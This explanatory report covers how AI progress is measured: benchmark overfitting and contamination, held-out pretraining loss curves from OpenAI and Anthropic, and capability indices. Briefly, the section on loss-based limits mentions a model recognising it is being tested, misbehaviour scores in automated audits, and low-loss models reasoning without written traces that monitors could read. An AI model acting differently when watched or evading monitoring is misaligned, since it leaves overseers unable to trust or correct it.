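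### How repeated use wears out a secret set

A test can lose its value even if no questions leak, because a developer who keeps every change that raises the score will keep some that help only on those questions. The more often the developer does this, the more the score reflects luck.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an extreme version that requires no ability. In it, a secret test of 500 true-or-false questions reports only the total score. A competitor submits 100 sets of random answers. Each set scores about 50%, but chance moves the score up or down by around 2 points. The competitor then reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, so all 100 sets are now slightly better than chance on this test.

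On average, each set is now right on about 51.8% of the questions. The competitor then answers each question by majority vote among the 100 sets. The small advantages add up, so the final answers score about 64%. On new questions they would score 50%.

The error that luck adds to a score in this way grows roughly with √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of questions. A hundred times as many submissions can therefore produce about ten times the error, until the score approaches its ceiling.

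Blum and Hardt's solution, the Ladder, reveals a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Competitors therefore can't use small, lucky gains to guide their next submissions. For *k* submissions and a test of *n* questions, the guaranteed limit on the error grows only with the cube root of log(*kn*), so on a 500-question test, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises it by about 13%. But a one-point margin would also hide a real monthly improvement of half a point.

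*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork et al., 2015) describes a method that compares a result on the training data with the result on the held-out set. If the two are close, the method reports only the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out set. If they differ, it reports the held-out result with some random noise added.

In a test of the new method, none of the 10,000 variables in the data had any connection with the outcome. An analyst who used an ordinary held-out set to choose 500 of them appeared to reach 63% accuracy, when the true figure was 50%. With the new method, the analyst could see that the chosen variables did not predict the outcome.

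In practice, the effect of reusing a test set has usually been much smaller. Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that researchers had used for years, by following the original procedure. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it, but they ranked in nearly the same order, and the newer models kept their full advantage. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test, the newest ones should have lost the most, so the new images were probably harder. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined 120 competitions on the website Kaggle and found little sign that competitors had substantially fitted their models to the test sets.

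One likely reason is that real developers try ideas they expect to work, so luck plays a smaller role than it would if they guessed at random. But ImageNet's test had 50,000 images, while many tests of frontier models have fewer than 100 tasks. OpenAI's small code sample may also be easier to overfit than a large one, especially if staff use it to choose between training methods.

The best defence is a second secret set that the developer uses only to test finished versions. If scores keep rising on the everyday set but not on the second, the everyday set is no longer a reliable measure of progress. Its owner can then write new questions and publish the old ones so that outsiders can check them for errors.

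### Checking a finished model

Evaluators can also look for signs of contamination after training by writing new questions that match an old test in style and difficulty, then comparing a model's scores on the two. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this in 2024 for GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the roughly 1,200 new questions, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

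Such a check can miss a false gain the size of a month's progress. With about 1,200 questions in each set and scores near 90%, the difference between a model's two scores has a standard error of 1.2 points, so the check has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 3.4 points. Altered copies of the original questions, such as Chen and colleagues' disguised coding projects, allow a more precise comparison because each question has a counterpart.

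A memorisation probe is a test for evidence that a model has seen a particular text, usually based on the probabilities the model gives to the words. Researchers measure a probe by how often it rates a text from the training data as more likely to have been seen than a text from outside it, so guessing would score 50%. A widely used probe, Min-K% Prob, scored about 72% in the tests published with it in 2023. Duan and colleagues (2024) then tested several probes on models whose training data is public, and most results were below 60%. They found that the earlier success came partly from comparing old texts with new ones, which a probe can tell apart by their subject matter.

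Even a much better probe would wrongly flag many clean questions. Suppose it catches 80% of leaked questions and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, and that 25 of a test's 500 questions have leaked. It will flag 20 leaked questions and about 48 clean ones, so only about three in ten flagged questions will have leaked.

Oren and colleagues (2023) found a way to control false alarms by testing a whole benchmark at once. Many benchmarks are files with the questions in a fixed order. A model that wasn't trained on the file should be no more likely to give that order the highest probability than any other. If an evaluator compares the original order with 99 random ones, the original will rank first by chance only once in 100 times. The method reliably detected tests that appeared at least ten times in a small model's training data, but it often missed single copies. It also requires the probabilities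 a model assigns to words, which the developers of closed models often don't provide.

Anthropic has used a language model to judge whether Claude memorised answers to SWE-bench. The model compares each of Claude's repairs with the original and scores the likelihood of memorisation from 0 to 1, according to *Benchmark Contamination*. Short repairs are difficult to judge because two programmers working independently might write the same line.

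### Tests held by outsiders

If a developer holds the test questions, outsiders have to trust the developer not to train on them. An independent organisation can hold the questions instead, but it needs money and access to models, and both often come from developers.

The best-known dispute over keeping evaluation sets out of training data concerns FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, when the previous best was about 2%. Epoch AI then disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, which some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised and said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had agreed verbally not to train on them.

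Epoch set aside about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10%. OpenAI's own test had used a different version of o3 with more computation, and a different set of problems, so Epoch's result does not show that OpenAI had trained on the problems.

Epoch's later comparison on the original Tier 4 had only 28 problems that OpenAI had seen and 20 that it had not. At scores near 50%, the difference in score between the two groups has a standard error of about 15 points, so an advantage would have to be around 40 points for Epoch to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Epoch's failure to find an advantage for OpenAI is therefore only weak evidence that there was none.

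ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, keeps two hidden sets. Competitors submit their programs, and the organisers run them on the fully private set without an internet connection. The developers of closed models won't hand over their models, so ARC Prize has to send them questions from a "semi-private" set and rely on agreements that the companies won't keep the data. A leak of those questions would not expose the fully private set.

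Models can learn a benchmark's format even when its test questions are kept secret. In late 2025 ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' number-to-colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned colours or the name of the test. It took this as a sign that ARC puzzles were well represented in the training data. The model may have learned the code entirely from the public puzzles.

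### What outsiders can verify

Anyone can run a better filter on published training data, such as the Allen Institute for AI's data for Olmo 3, and see what the developer's filter missed, but the largest companies don't publish their data.

Evaluators usually receive evidence about the model rather than its training data. For its pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also had access to the model for ten business days and ran a few tests of its own, which allowed it to check whether the scores were plausible. However, model access alone does not let an evaluator search the training data or count how often a developer has used a test.

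OpenAI's codebase sample is even harder to check, because nobody outside the company can write a matching set of new questions. Developers also have commercial reasons to reveal little. Pachocki (2026) says in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that OpenAI hesitated to publish even the results because they show competitors more clearly where it stands.

As a stronger check, auditors could read a company's training algorithms and datasets, as Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) suggest in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They propose this to catch a company that makes its model look weaker to stay under a limit, but it would also reveal test data in the training set. They also think a third party could fairly easily build one set of texts for measuring every company's models.

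The third party would still have to run the model on the text. If it sends the text to the company, the company may train the next version on it, and companies will not send out their most valuable models. Kaplan supports having evaluators work inside the laboratories, where they could run the test themselves and take the text away afterwards. They would need some new text for each version in case a copy stayed behind, but would also have to reuse enough text to keep the results comparable from month to month.

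## Pretraining loss on held-out text as a measure of progress

OpenAI and Anthropic both measure pretraining loss on code they have kept out of training. The test needs no questions or answer key. The evaluator runs a pretrained model over the text and looks up the probability it assigned to each token that actually comes next.

### Calculating the loss

For a text of *N* tokens, let *p*₁ be the probability the model gave to the first token, *p*₂ the probability it gave to the second after reading the first, and so on. The loss is

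*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*N*

Researchers also call it cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity, and perplexity itself is *e* to the power *L*.

A model that has read `return` in the line of code `return price + tax` might give a probability of 50% to `price`, then 80% to `+`, then 10% to `tax`. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, 1.07. The perplexity is 2.9, which means the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among three equally likely tokens each time. If the next version gives `tax` 20%, the loss falls to 0.84, even if both versions rate some other token as more likely.

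In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) describes the same calculation and points out that it measures prediction rather than success at tasks. Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor. A program could use the model's probabilities to store likely tokens in fewer bits, so a lower loss means a smaller file. If the loss fell from 0.91 to 0.76, the file would shrink by about 16%.

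### No pass mark, but a floor

A model can't improve its score on a benchmark question it already answers correctly. Its loss on held-out text can still improve, because raising the probability of the right token from 90% to 95% lowers the loss.

But loss can't fall to zero on real code. The programmer might have called the variable `tax` or `vat`, and if both names were equally likely, even a perfect predictor would give each 50%, for a loss of 0.69 on that token. Averaged over the whole text, this unavoidable loss is the floor for any model, and nobody knows how high it is for a real codebase.

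Developers can estimate it by training small models first. OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) fitted the curve

*L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *c*

where *C* is the computation used in training, *b* is negative and *c* is the estimated floor. From models that used no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on its internal code. That is good evidence that the curve works over this range, but *c* describes a model with unlimited computation, so it is much less certain.

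The floor affects how impressive a fall in loss is. If the floor were 0.3, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove a quarter of the avoidable loss. If it were 0.6, the same fall would remove nearly half. A flattening curve could mean that progress has slowed or that little avoidable loss remains.

### OpenAI's curve

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The table gives the main values, from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and 凤凰网. The last column is Anthropic's combined capability index, which Kaplan used in his reply.

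| OpenAI model | Loss | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

According to Pachocki, a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI has also found that its models can complete more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls.

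The mathematics is real, but one model at 0.76 does not establish a threshold there. The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 also doesn't specify which abilities should appear, so it will be hard to check. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky complaining that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

### How far it moves in a month

Cotra and Denain fitted two joined straight lines to the data, leaving out the internal model. The slope changes in February 2026.

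| Period | Fall per year | Fall per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to early 2026 | 0.022 | 0.0018 |
| Since February 2026 | 0.156 | 0.013 |

The second line is about seven times steeper than the first. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's estimate ranges from four to ten times depending on how the trend is fitted. Loss did not decline steadily in the earlier period, which complicates the comparison. It fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and then, as Mowshowitz notes, changed little in the almost three years to GPT-5.2.

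At the 2026 rate, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in four months. At the earlier rate, it would take about a year and a half to reach 0.70.

Whether a month's fall in loss is larger than the error depends on the sample. Suppose the sample has 500 files, and the difference in loss between two versions has a standard deviation of 0.03 across files. The standard error of the average difference is then 0.03/√500, or 0.0013. The 2026 monthly fall is ten times that, so a developer could reliably detect progress after about nine days. At the earlier rate, detecting progress would take two months. With only 100 files, the error would more than double, but a month's progress at the 2026 rate would still be clearly detectable.

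Loss on held-out text is far more sensitive than the coding benchmarks, because every token contributes to the result and the score does not depend on random variation in the model's answers. But loss changes only when the developer has a new pretrained model. Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5 came out two months apart and have the same published loss, 0.250. Loss would show no progress between versions like these, however much training after pretraining had improved the model.

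### Could the bend be an artefact?

Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI used cl100k for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the newer o200k from GPT-4o on.

If the newer tokenizer splits the same code into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and 950 under the new one. GPT-4's loss of 0.910 per token would total 910 for the file, or 0.958 per token under the new tokenizer. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be an improvement of nearly 6%, while the published figures show less than 1%. In that case, part of the flat stretch before 2026 would be measurement error, and the later acceleration would be smaller.

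But a one-off change in 2024 can't explain a fall in 2026. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the loss per byte of text, since the bytes are the same for every model.

The small sample is harder to dismiss, and it could mean that Toby Ord is right that the result is an artefact. If OpenAI's training data for 2026 happened to contain much more code like the sample's, loss would fall sharply on the sample but much less on other text. The best check is another loss curve, measured on different text.

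### Anthropic's curve

On 30 November, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own losses, and Kaplan published them four days later. 凤凰网 lists the values below. It dates Fable 5.2 to September, but Anthropic released the model on 9 November, as it announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

| Date | Anthropic model | Loss | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Claude 1 | 0.313 | – |
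| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 0.295 | – |
| June 2024 to February 2025 | Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130, 133, 140 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 0.250 | – |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| August 2026 | Internal model | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| September 2026 | Internal model | 0.231 | 181.8 |
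| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| November 2026 | Internal model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Ifeng (凤凰网) describes the curve as much steeper in 2026. METR is more cautious. According to Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's.

The caution seems right, because the released models show no acceleration. Their loss fell by 0.0021 a month from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview, and by 0.0019 a month from Mythos Preview in April to Fable 5.2 in November. The steeper part comes from the internal models, whose loss fell by 0.0043 a month between August and November, but three models over three months are little evidence. Mixing internal and released models on one chart also exaggerates the slope, because the internal ones are plotted at an earlier stage. Anthropic's internal model from August had almost the same loss as Fable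 5.2, which customers received in November.

### Comparing the two companies

Fable 5.2's loss on code is 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra's is 0.761, but only the shapes of their loss curves can be compared, because each company measures loss on its own code and in its own units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Repetitive code is easier to predict than varied code, so it produces a lower loss. The size of a tokenizer's vocabulary also changes the figure, even for equally capable models (O'Shei, 2026, *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*). If one company reported loss per byte and the other loss per token, that alone could explain a threefold difference, because a token of code is usually several bytes long.

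The slopes have the same problem, so OpenAI's 0.013 a month can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.002. Percentage changes are somewhat better, because a constant difference in units cancels out. OpenAI's loss fell by 16% from GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's fell by 15% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Fable 5.2. The drop is 19% for both companies if it is measured to their internal models of November 2026. The floors could still differ, so these figures don't prove that the companies made equal progress.

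### Catching up or speeding up?

The two companies may have improved by similar amounts, but Anthropic's loss fell fairly steadily, while OpenAI's barely changed for years and then dropped.

This fits an explanation by the LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. In gw's account, a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, combined two years of ordinary research, and OpenAI followed it with several larger training runs on computing power it had already built up. GPT-6.2 came five or six months after Spud, which is enough time for such runs if each took three or four months, the usual outside estimate, especially if some overlapped. gw is not certain that this is what happened, but considers it the leading explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out.

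Alternatively, research itself may have sped up, perhaps because AI now does much of it. METR found other evidence of this at Anthropic, but OpenAI's curve is not yet enough to distinguish the two explanations. If OpenAI was catching up, the curve should flatten again once the company has used up its backlog, whereas faster research should keep the loss falling steeply until the models approach the floor.

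More data could give an answer sooner. Raschka would like the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis. The 2026 models should lie on the same curve as the earlier ones if they only used more computation, and below it if OpenAI's methods improved. Repeating the measurement on a second sample would also test Ord's suggestion.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

OpenAI's own figures provide the strongest objection to using loss as a general measure of progress. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly equal losses, but their index scores are 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 predicts the code better than o3 does but scores only 137. The three Claude Sonnet models show the same pattern on a smaller scale.

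Reinforcement learning explains most of this. It trained o1 and o3 to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, and Pachocki acknowledges that such reasoning does not reduce a model's loss.

Even among recent Claude models, the drop in loss is a poor guide to how much the index rises. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, loss fell by 0.002 and the index rose by 4.7 points. From Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2, loss fell by 0.006, three times as much, but the index rose by only 2.0 points. The internal model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored 1.6 points lower.

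The two measures also accelerated at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether a constant rate of progress could explain four measures of capability. Three showed strong evidence of acceleration. Separate trends for reasoning models and other models fit best, with a jump between them and progress two to three times faster among reasoning models. That change began in 2024, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat.

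The fourth measure, which came from WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. WeirdML V2 is a coding test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools. The other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. So progress in general ability may have sped up less in 2024 than those three measures suggest.

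In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly, but Techkoll reports that neither Epoch's capability index nor METR's shows a break in trend at that time. In a note of 5 December, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich of METR suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output. A model that reasons productively for 50,000 tokens can beat one with a lower loss that gains little after 5,000, and both indices allow long outputs. If OpenAI's progress came mainly from better use of output until 2025 and mainly from better prediction in 2026, its models' overall capability could have risen at a steady rate throughout.

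METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports, and this one offers only a hypothesis. But evaluators could test it by making models answer immediately, without reasoning. If the hypothesis is right, scores under that restriction should improve faster in 2026, along with the loss.

### When better prediction does not give better answers

Even before reinforcement learning, the same fall in loss can accompany very different changes in ability. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens in a program are easy to predict. Suppose one token in 100 decides whether the program works, and a new version of the model raises the probability of the right choice there from 10% to 50%. The loss falls by 0.016. It would fall by the same amount if the model instead became 1.6% more confident about the other 99 tokens, such as brackets and indentation, but the program would fail as often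 as before.

A model also lowers its loss by matching what people write, whether or not it is true. If 60% of web pages answer a question wrongly and 40% correctly, the lowest possible loss on those answers is 0.67, which a model reaches by giving the wrong answer a probability of 60%. A model that gave the right answer a probability of 90% would have a loss of 1.42. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves a related result for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data, it must invent such facts at a rate close to the share of them that appear only once in that data.

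Experiments have found similar gaps between pretraining loss and later performance. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), Liu, Xie and colleagues trained small models on artificial data for which they knew the lowest possible loss. Models that had all come close to it still differed in how well they learned other tasks, depending on their size, training time and training algorithm. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues compared two versions of a one-billion-parameter model, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After fine-tuning, the version trained on more tokens did over 2% worse on several benchmarks.

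By contrast, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that models of different sizes performed about equally well on benchmarks when their losses were equal. On some tests the models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain value, and then improved steadily. This supports Pachocki's idea that abilities appear at particular losses. But all the models had the same training data, tokenizer and basic design, and none had gone through reinforcement learning.

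Those conditions probably explain much of the disagreement. Loss is a good guide when little else changes, as with neighbouring checkpoints from one training run, but a weaker one for released models a year apart, which usually differ in all these respects.

A developer may not need loss to forecast benchmark results. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) predicts accuracy directly from the training budget. With a fixed ratio of training tokens to model size, the logarithm of accuracy followed a simple power law on several popular benchmarks. This forecast larger models' results better than the earlier approach of predicting loss first and then accuracy from loss.

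### Limits based on loss

凤凰网 summarises the case for using loss to set the common limits that Pachocki proposed. Loss reflects broad ability in one number and saturates less easily than benchmarks. A developer can also measure it before reinforcement learning starts, and possibly before a dangerous ability shows up in any test. Cotra, quoted by Mowshowitz, calls it a natural measure to set limits around.

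Held-out loss is also a better basis for a limit than training computation, which existing laws use. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations, and most Claude models released in 2026 used less. Better training methods let a developer reach a lower loss with the same computation, and a loss limit would register that progress, unlike a computation limit.

Kaplan agrees that loss is useful but objects to making it the main limit, first because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's code would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

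Second, a developer could easily make its loss look worse. Late in pretraining, developers usually reduce the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, and this lowers the loss. A company near a limit could change that schedule, add other training goals, or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format, without harming the finished product. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this would cost the company almost nothing. Raising the reported loss by 0.02 would hide about six weeks of progress at OpenAI's 2026 pace. Making a capability index look worse would require selling a weaker product or lying, which auditors could catch more easily.

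Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a faulty reward in even one can teach a model bad habits. In Anthropic's automated audits, Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four related models, had a misbehaviour score of 3.19, compared with 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this result preliminary. It is also weak evidence, because Fable 5.2 was the most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

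Models with lower loss also pose a risk because they can do more without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but argues that the models used as monitors will improve as well. O’Shei objects more broadly that loss can't show what an agent will do once it has access to real systems, and would prefer limits based on tests of its behaviour.

Pachocki's proposal already allows for other measurements, so Kaplan's first objection supports adding a second limit rather than dropping the limit on loss. The second objection is more serious. OpenAI's curve is informative partly because the company had no reason to make its models look weak, but a binding limit would give it one.

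Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Evaluators inside the companies would test unreleased models, and a company might have to wait some days before using a new model for research. A capability index would catch cases like o3, but it can be measured only after reinforcement learning, when the model the limit was meant to prevent may already exist.

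## Combining many benchmarks into one capability scale

A capability index gives each model one number, estimated from its results on many benchmarks. Unlike pretraining loss, it reflects what a model gains from reinforcement learning, and it can keep rising after individual benchmarks have saturated. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) describes the method behind both Epoch AI's index and Anthropic's.

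### One ability for each model

The method assumes that every model has an ability *C*, and that every benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope α. The expected score is

*s* = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

The function σ, called the logistic function, is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope describes how quickly scores rise as ability grows. It is steep if all the questions are about equally hard, and shallow if they range from easy to very hard. The equation also works backwards, because the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer equals the slope times the gap:

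ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)) = α(*C* − *D*)

The equation doesn't fix the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves the expected scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They then fitted the other values to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

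GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The fit used no release dates, so it did not assume this steady rise.

### Linking an old test to a new one

Suppose three models have these scores, and nobody ran model C on the old test.

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 12% |
| B | 88% | 50% |
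| C | – | 88% |

Give the old test a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The log odds of its scores are then the abilities themselves.

- A's ability is ln(0.73/0.27), or 1, and B's is ln(0.88/0.12), or 2.
- B scores 50% on the new test, so that test's difficulty must equal B's ability, 2.
- A's score of 12% on the new test has log odds of −2. So α(1 − 2) = −2, and the new test's slope is 2.
- C's score of 88% has log odds of 2. So 2(*C* − 2) = 2, and C's ability is 3.

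C is as far ahead of B as B is of A, but the old test would have hidden this. C's expected score on it is σ(3), or 95%, so B would have led A by 15 points and C would have led B by only 7.

The link depends on the models that took both tests. If B had scored 90% on the old test instead of 88%, the same steps would put C's ability at 3.4, although C never took that test. A real index spreads this risk over many models and benchmarks, but the risk is greatest for the newest models, which have taken few of the same tests as older models.

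### What a score near the ceiling adds

A small gain in ability raises a score of *s* by α*s*(1 − *s*) times the gain. The product *s*(1 − *s*) is 0.25 at a score of 50% and 0.029 at 97%, so the same gain raises a 97% score about one-ninth as much as a 50% score.

Chance error in the score also shrinks near 100%, but by less than the steepness of the curve. Dividing the standard error of the score by that steepness gives the standard error of the ability, which is 1/(α√(*ns*(1 − *s*))) for *n* questions, a score of *s* and a slope of α. With 500 questions and a slope of 1, the standard error of the ability is 0.09 at a score of 50% and 0.26 at 97%.

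A saturated test can therefore stay in the index without doing harm, but it provides little information about the best models. Measuring those models requires tests on which they score somewhere in the middle, and Anthropic found in April 2026 that most of its benchmarks were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview. Tests that are much too hard also provide little information. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models had yet done well on them.

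### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies the method to public scores and updates the results. To make the numbers easier to read, it rescales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One original unit equals about 24 points on this scale, so 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year.

The index is best known for its evidence that progress sped up in 2024. Ho and colleagues fitted two joined lines to the record-setting models and found that progress was 1.95 times as fast after April 2024, with the slope rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. Epoch AI found a similar acceleration of 90% in the same month on its rescaled index. With data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI instead fitted separate lines to two groups of models. The line for 10 record-setting models without long reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises by 6 points a year. The line for 13 reasoning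 models since September 2024 rises by 14 points a year.

Two years of records after a change in the pace of progress can make a reasonable case that it happened, but detecting one within a few months is much harder. Ho and colleagues tested their detector on simulated data, where they knew whether progress had accelerated. With moderate noise, it caught a doubling of speed within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. If one period in five contained a real doubling and the detector never missed it, 100 periods would produce 20 true alarms and about 30 false ones. Ho and colleagues recommend the detector only for flagging cases that deserve a closer look.

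The same difficulty appeared in real data in the summer of 2026. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June, and no model in Epoch's data had beaten it by mid-August, when the trend line had reached 164.5. But Epoch's 90% band for the next record ran from 161.2 to 169.9, so two months without a new record were consistent with either steady progress or a slowdown.

### Anthropic's version

Anthropic introduced its own version in the system card it published with its model Mythos Preview. This version covers about 300 models, most of them from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Unpublished tests are less likely to have leaked, and the company can write new ones when the old ones become too easy. But only a few models and tests connect the internal results with the public ones, so Anthropic warns against comparing its scores with Epoch's.

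Outsiders also can't repeat the calculation. Anthropic published the first results only as a chart, so a statistical consultant who has worked with METR and Epoch had to read the values off it for *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*.

Anthropic uses the index as a warning sign. Its safety policy has a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing the research, which the company takes to mean a sustained doubling. The test has three steps:

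1. Take each model at its best setting, and keep only those that set a new record for Anthropic.
2. Choose one of the three models before the newest as a breakpoint.
3. Fit one line up to the breakpoint and another after it, and divide the later slope by the earlier one.

For Mythos Preview, the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, but a single model, announced two months after the breakpoint, determines that later slope. If Anthropic had waited two more months to announce it, the later slope would have been about half as steep and the ratio close to 2.

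The distance from the earlier trend depends less on timing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 fits one line through the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview is about 5.8 points above that line, or about five months of progress at that rate. Opus 4.7, released nine days after the Mythos announcement, is only about 1 point above the line, which is within the usual error.

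The jump seems to have been limited to one model, perhaps a larger one, rather than shared by all the models Anthropic was training that spring. The slope test can't show this because it excludes Opus 4.7 for scoring below Mythos Preview.

The index also can't show why a slope changed. Anthropic concluded that AI assistance had not caused the bend, mainly because the people behind the identified gains said in interviews that AI had not helped them much. The company admits that this is the part of its case it can least support publicly. METR's later estimate of a doubling at Anthropic used internal records as well as test scores.

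By September 2026 the bend was still there but had not become sharper. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a score of 161.98, above the old line but roughly on the trend since Mythos Preview. The company sees no further acceleration in that result.

### One month against the published intervals

The two indices have different scales, so a month on each has to be compared with that index's own error.

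| | Epoch's index | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Points a year | 14 | 13.6, before Mythos Preview |
| Points a month | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Example | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
| Published interval | 159.3 to 165.8 (90%) | 158.2 to 169.0 (95%) |
| Width in months of progress | 5½ | 9½ |

A comparison between two versions depends on the error in the difference between their scores. Epoch's intervals imply standard errors of about 2.0 points for Fable 5 and 1.8 for GPT-5.5 Pro, the previous record-holder. If those errors were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 2.7 points, and two versions would have to be four and a half months apart for the expected gain to be twice that error. The true standard error is probably lower, because both models were scored on many of the same tests, so part of the error is common to both and cancels out. An interval for the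 gap between two models would therefore be more useful than one for each model.

Anthropic's intervals may be too narrow. In the Mythos Preview card, the company describes fitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and using the spread of the results. Those subsets overlap heavily, so the results differ less than they would with a fresh set of benchmarks. For a simple average of *n* benchmark scores with variance *v*, the variance across the subsets is

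(*v*/0.8*n*) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.25*v*/*n*

The sampling variance of the average is *v*/*n*, four times as large, so an interval taken directly from the spread would be half as wide as it should be. The index is more complicated than an average, so the correction factor would not be exactly two, but it would still widen the interval.

### A weighted average and its revisions

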